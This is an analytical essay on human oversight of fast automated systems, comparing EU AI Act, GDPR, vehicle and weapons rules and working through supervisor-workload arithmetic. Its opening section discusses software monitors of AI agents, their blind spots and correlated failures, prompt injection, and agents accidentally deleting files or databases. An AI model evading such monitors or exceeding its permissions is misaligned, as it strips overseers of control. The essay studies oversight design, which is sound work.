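### Can software do the supervising?

If people can't read 9.2 million transcripts, or review two actions a second, it seems natural to let software do it. Anthropic already does this in its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Blocking first is right for irreversible acts because it gives the person time to think. But a classifier finds only what its designers thought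 of. This one would probably have let the Philadelphia tip through, since that model was meant to have internet access.

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which software approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they get tired of it and stop reading. He also points out that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries about agents that accidentally delete files or clear a database, and even more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document it reads.

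False alarms are the other difficulty. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 1,000 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about ten people a full eight-hour shift, and those people would soon learn that almost all alerts are false.

Permission limits are less sophisticated and in some ways better. A person decides beforehand, for example, that the agent may read the applications but not the payroll, draft emails but not send them, and spend at most 50 euros. Hidden instructions can't make the agent use an account it doesn't have. The weakness of these limits, like that of the Philadelphia instructions, is that somebody has to anticipate the harmful action. It helps to list what the agent may do and block everything else.

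Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons". One could argue that supervision by software still counts, since people write the rules, choose the thresholds and receive the alerts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar position. It holds that oversight which only reacts to an agent's behaviour has structural limits, and that oversight exercised in advance is compatible with Article 14. If reactive oversight isn't effective enough by itself, providers would even have a duty to design for advance oversight as well.

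The paper treats advance oversight as an addition to reactive oversight, and the text of Article 14 supports that. Limits set in March don't amount to oversight in June if nobody has since checked whether they still make sense. Overseeing an agent also differs from overseeing the software that monitors it, because a supervisor who sees only the alerts can't tell what the monitor has missed. If the monitor and the agent run on similar models, they may make the same mistakes, as the Patriot batteries did when they all misclassified a Navy jet as a missile.

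Software supervision seems to count as oversight by natural persons only if someone can change the rules and stop the agents, and regularly reviews a random sample of what the software let through. If the agents take a million actions a day and 0.1% of them are harmful, a daily sample of 1,000 would contain one harmful action on average, and a reviewer would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. That is too slow to protect the person affected that day, but a week of samples would almost certainly reveal the problem, provided that the reviewer recognises it, which is much sooner than 72 days.

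Human approval can then be reserved for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require approval of every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agents and so has an interest in less friction, but its data support the advice for coding. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test before release. An employer can't test the rejection of a job applicant in the same way, and the data give no reason to oppose required approval for a narrow class of irreversible actions. For a typical coding agent, that might mean a dozen decisions in an afternoon, which one person can make properly. For the hiring agent, it means reviewing 250 rejections, which takes more than four hours at one minute each, and an employer who bought the agent to save that time will be reluctant to require the reviews.

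## How the definitions compare when the system is faster, busier or better than the person

An employer who wants a person to check 250 rejections can make the agent wait for approval, let it send them unless the person objects, or decide beforehand which ones it may send. The legal texts also differ on how the person exercises control, especially on what happens if the person does nothing.

| Text | Who controls | What they must be able to do | When | If they don't |
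|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road conventions, Articles 8 and 13 of the 1968 text | Driver | Control the vehicle | At all times | The driver breaks the law |
| 1968 convention, Article 34bis | No human, while the system drives | Nothing | – | National law and technical rules decide |
| UN Regulation 79 (2017 version) | Driver | Overpower assisted steering | At any time | Warnings, then lane keeping switches off |
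| UN Regulation 171 | Driver | Watch the road, override, switch off | Continuously | Warnings, then an automatic stop |
| UN Regulation 157 | System, then driver | Take over on request | Normally at least 10 s to respond | The car brakes to a standstill |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | System, with a fallback user for some features | Take over, if there is a fallback user | A time the manufacturer must justify | The vehicle stops in a safe place |
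| German Road Traffic Act | Technical supervisor | Release a manoeuvre, switch off | No figure in seconds | The vehicle stays stopped |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | User-in-charge or licensed operator | Take over, or respond to problems | By the end of the transition period; no figure for operators | The vehicle must cope with a user who doesn't respond |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commander and operator | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Possibly only before launch | The weapon continues within its set time and area |
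| Geneva text | Responsible chain of command | Foresee effects and set limits | Mostly before the attack | The attack continues within the limits |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer whom the deployer assigns | Understand, monitor, override, stop | During use, with no time given | Usually unspecified; nobody may act on an unconfirmed face match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reviewer with real authority | Change the decision | Before it takes effect, or when someone contests it | The decision counts as solely automated |

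Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a gate if the system needs their approval to act, and a switch if they can only intervene. These roles are neighbouring levels on a widely used scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. This reverses what happens when the person does nothing. Regulation 171 made the same reversal when it let cars start lane changes by themselves. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a switch that works, whereas lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate.

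*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) finds that the literature on meaningful human control has no scored test, with thresholds, for comparing systems against a legal standard. Four rougher tests can still help compare these arrangements: whether the person has time to act, whether one person can handle the volume, whether they can tell when the system is wrong, and whether intervening improves the outcome.

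| Form of control | Time to act | Volume | Spotting a mistake | Improving the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct operation | Only at human speeds | One machine per person | Fairly good, if the person pays attention | Depends on the person's skill |
| Approval of each act | Yes, if waiting is safe | Poor | Needs a source besides the system | Only if the person catches more than they spoil |
| Power to override | Only if harm arrives slowly | Poor, and easy to overlook | Hardest, since nothing prompts a check | Same condition as approval |
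| Operating limits | Not needed during operation | Good | Someone has to foresee the mistake | Blocks some useful acts too |
| Assigned responsibility | Not needed | Good | Often only afterwards | Can improve the next case |

### How soon the harm arrives

Rules that require a human at the moment of action seem likely to fail first as machines get faster, and some already have on the road. Regulation 157 leaves sudden emergencies to the car. In Baum and Laux's example of emergency braking, a driver can't correct the braking while it happens but might be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, within a range set by law. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that when reaction times are very short, an aircraft might prevent its pilot from overriding some of the commands that keep it within safe limits.

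But the time a person has to step in depends on how soon the harm arrives, and a fast computer doesn't always cause harm quickly. Software can reject 250 applicants in a second, but the rejection emails can still wait until Monday. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided, against his orders, that this was probably a false alarm, and waited about 20 minutes to find out that he was right. The system had raised the alarm quickly, but he had time to doubt it because missiles take time to arrive.

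A fast system can act before a person has time to veto it, whereas a system that needs approval has to wait. But a ship's crew that has to approve each shot may respond too slowly to save the ship. Approval rules therefore tend to fail when somebody in charge decides that waiting is too risky and abolishes them.

Sometimes the purpose of requiring human involvement is to slow the system down. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of individual trades. The software would then have to trade more slowly, because no human could keep up with its current speed.

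### Forty systems and one supervisor

Suppose one supervisor looks after 40 systems, and each requests help every 30 minutes. That makes 80 requests an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, the supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour:

40 systems × 2 requests an hour × 0.5 minutes ÷ 60 minutes = 67%

Requests can still have to wait despite this apparently comfortable margin, because they don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, two-thirds of them come while the supervisor is already busy, and the average wait is about 30 seconds. About 58% of requests would still be waiting after ten seconds, the minimum that Regulation 157 normally gives a driver to respond. With 54 systems, the load is 90%, which leaves the supervisor six free minutes an hour, and the average wait is over two minutes.

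If requests triple, the original 40 systems send 240 an hour and the load is 200%. The supervisor can answer only 120, so the queue grows by 120 every hour for as long as the systems keep sending requests. After one hour, a new request has 120 others ahead of it, which will take the supervisor an hour to answer.

If each system stops until it gets an answer, at most 40 requests can be open at once, one per system. About 20 systems would be stopped at any moment, and each request would take around ten minutes from start to finish. This case is closer to what happened to Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut. If all 40 systems requested help at once, the last would wait 19.5 minutes before the supervisor got to it. Answering all of them within two minutes would take ten supervisors.

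This covers only the systems that send requests for help. To use a power to override, the supervisor also has to watch the others. At a load of 67%, the requests leave 20 minutes an hour for this, or 30 seconds per system. If the supervisor checks each system for 30 seconds once an hour, a fault that is visible for five minutes has only about a 9% chance of overlapping with a check. A company will notice a backlog of approvals, but it may mistake a supervisor who misses every fault for one who had few faults to catch.

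US railway rules address these human limits. Crootof and colleagues report that designers of systems that automatically stop trains to prevent accidents must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later check them. A regulator could require the same kind of record from a robotaxi company that assumes its staff need 30 seconds per request.

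The AI Act's risk classification could increase the demand for supervisors. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the Commission may consider how autonomously a system acts when assessing its risk. More autonomous systems are therefore more likely to need human oversight, although they are often the hardest to oversee.

### Seeing the problem through the same system

Even a supervisor with plenty of time needs some way to recognise a mistake. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist who examines a scan that software has also examined with a surgeon whose display shows structures hidden beneath tissue and bone. Both may have the same legal power to reject what the software shows them, but the radiologist can check it against the scan. The surgeon sees the hidden anatomy through the software, and may have nothing to compare it with if the software draws an artery in the wrong place.

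The Patriot crews were in much the same position as the surgeon, whereas the child protection workers in Allegheny County, who had spoken to the caller, were more like the radiologist.

False information can also mislead people who operate a machine directly. Crootof and colleagues explain that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff had the authority to intervene, but their actions made the accident worse by uncovering the core, part of which melted.

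### When the system is usually right

As a system improves, a person overseeing it can make fewer mistaken interventions before they outnumber the useful ones. If the overseer corrects half of the software's errors, the limit is about one right answer spoiled in every 18 when the software is 90% accurate, and one in 198 when it is 99% accurate. At 99.9%, the limit is about one in 2,000, and a person who can stay within it may not need the software.

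Even a mediocre reviewer can help a lot when the software is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found error rates of 93% for the automated accusations and 44% when a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is still very high, but human review probably prevented many false accusations.

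Distrusting a machine can also be dangerous. The captain of the destroyer USS John McCain had learned not to rely on its error-prone new navigation system and often ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode was more dangerous, because it removed safeguards and let steering control move between stations without the crew realising. In August 2017 the crew lost track of which station was steering, and the ship hit another vessel, killing ten sailors.

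### Which limits depend on prediction

Operating limits don't require a person to be involved at the moment of action, so they should still work when the system gets faster, though time limits become less restrictive. If the hiring agent that takes 1,440 actions in four hours became ten times faster, a four-hour limit would allow 14,400 actions, whereas a limit of 250 emails would still allow only 250. For the same reason, a cap on the number of engagements restricts faster weapons more effectively than a cap on how long they may operate.

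Limits often depend on predictable behaviour. The ICRC wanted to keep the Geneva draft's requirements for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting. It considers them essential to making human control meaningful.

Some limits, however, hold even if the software behaves unpredictably. A munition with one warhead can't strike twice, and an agent without access to the payroll can't change anyone's salary unless it finds a way around the security. Limits that require the software to recognise something, such as "enemy radars only", depend much more on how it behaves. Even predictable software may not be enough, as with the munition that attacked a radar beside a hospital.

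Baum and Laux add that limits set in advance count as human involvement in a running system only if someone can inspect the results and revise the limits. Otherwise the limits are only part of the system's design. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a repeating cycle of setting limits, running the system and inspecting what it did. It suggests that the deployer could be responsible for this cycle under Article 26 of the AI Act. A faster system does more between inspections, so the deployer would have to inspect it more often or allow it to do less each time.

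### Who answers, and who can change anything

A company can answer for a crash that took a millisecond as easily as for one that took a minute, so assigning responsibility doesn't depend on a person's reaction time. *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' March statement to the Geneva experts, welcomed a sentence in the draft affirming that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. That sentence rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't ensure that the person blamed could have changed the outcome.

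Legal responsibility can also fail, for example when a company is bankrupt by the time a court rules against it. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the law professor Charlotte Tschider argues that problems in negligence and product liability law, including contracts that limit liability, distance companies that make AI products from the harm their products cause and reduce victims' chances of compensation. She proposes shifting liability from humans in the loop to humans outside it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns that British and EU law can make scapegoats of people for failures often beyond their control.

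After the McCain collision, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. Crootof and colleagues note that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system had faced any known consequences. The Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on other destroyers. In response to surveys of the fleet, it later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with a physical wheel and throttles, so sailors' complaints apparently did more to change the ships than the charges did.

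Responsibility can still amount to control if the responsible person or company can redesign the system. For example, a robotaxi company may be able to update 3,000 cars after a single crash.

### What is the person there to do?

The test of whether intervening improves the outcome makes most sense if the person is there to correct mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons for putting a human in the loop:

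- to correct errors, including bias and poor fit with a particular case
- to act as a backup when the system breaks down
- to give reasons for a decision
- to protect the dignity of the people affected
- to be accountable
- to show that somebody has done something about the risks
- to slow the system down
- to preserve a human job
- to help people use the system

These jobs require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision to a rejected applicant must understand it but may not need the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues also describe a "liability sponge", who only needs to be present to absorb blame. The person approving trades could do the job of slowing the market down without catching any errors.

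Lawmakers rarely specify which job they have in mind for the human. Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They notice a weakness in the software, add a human who seems to have the matching strength, and overlook the new problems the combination creates.

The Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how pilots can be expected to back up an automated system without being properly trained on it. Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system, and found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system. As a result, the training materials didn't explain it adequately, and airlines couldn't train their pilots on it properly.

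Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what not to do. Its oversight rule seemed to combine correcting errors with protecting dignity, and it made nobody responsible for the human and the machine as a whole. The final Act addresses part of this criticism by requiring deployers to assign trained people with real authority. But it still doesn't specify the main job of a recruiter who oversees hiring software. Planted mistakes are a good test if that job is to catch errors, but not if it is to make sure that applicants hear reasons from a person.

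Employers could also use the list of roles as an excuse. If their reviewers never caught a mistake, they could claim afterwards that the reviewers were there to protect dignity. Regulators would therefore need a record of the intended role before the system goes into use. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for designers who define the role well, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those who refuse to define it.

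### What to do when the machine is better

Some people would require a human to make certain decisions, however much better a system performs. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, imagines a person and an AI system that each make the right choice 99 times out of 100. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the person, but the person can be held responsible for the wrong choice. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria insisted at the September preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of weapons.

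According to the argument from dignity, letting a machine make certain decisions about people wrongs them, even when the result is correct. Crootof and colleagues think this might justify keeping human judges even if software could predict reoffending more accurately, and they note that France prohibits automated decisions in its courts. They add that the argument does not apply when the decision is about an incoming missile rather than a person.

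No improvement in accuracy can refute this position, but its defenders should acknowledge that keeping people involved can mean more errors. If software alone makes one error in 1,000 cases and people using it make five, keeping the people means 40 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. That may be worth accepting for prison sentences or decisions to kill, but not for parking fines, where the number of cases would soon make human approval a formality anyway.

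Others would drop overrides where they make outcomes worse. Abbink and colleagues even raise the possibility of a duty to replace human operators when machines protect people better. The best argument for this is that being killed because a frightened passenger grabbed the wheel is no better for a pedestrian than being killed by a software error. It seems wrong to accept more deaths merely because a human caused them.

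Good average performance doesn't show that a system is safe in the rare situations where people want an override. Most 737 Max flights landed safely, but on two others the pilots urgently needed to stop the automation. It seems better to remove overrides one function at a time, where people have been shown to be too slow or inaccurate, and to keep a way to stop the machine wherever stopping is safe.

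*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) suggests a similar division for critical infrastructure. Systems that must respond quickly run without routine human intervention, but within fixed safety constraints. A human supervisor can take over if the AI misinterprets a physical anomaly. In a large-scale failure or cyberattack, people make the political and ethical trade-offs.

A third group would move most of the control to design, certification and institutions. The people who do this work have time, which drivers and missile crews often lack. An engineer can spend months deciding how a car should respond to a pedestrian at night, and an inspector can refuse to approve the result. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator began requiring some applicants to design control rooms around current knowledge of how people use machines. Its guidelines on these interfaces are 563 pages long, while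 Article 14 of the AI Act is about one page long.

Crootof and colleagues favour regulating the human and the machine together, but recognise that their best examples come from industries in which failures kill people. Everyone agrees that a reactor meltdown should be prevented, whereas two inspectors could read the same 563 pages on hiring software and still disagree about what makes a shortlist fair.

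Certification also needs an institution that can refuse approval. A road authority can turn down a foreign carmaker, but armed forces often review their own weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* points out that the EU's rules provide oversight and an enforcement body but exclude state actors. In the United States, the senior officials who review an autonomous weapon work for the department that wants to use it.
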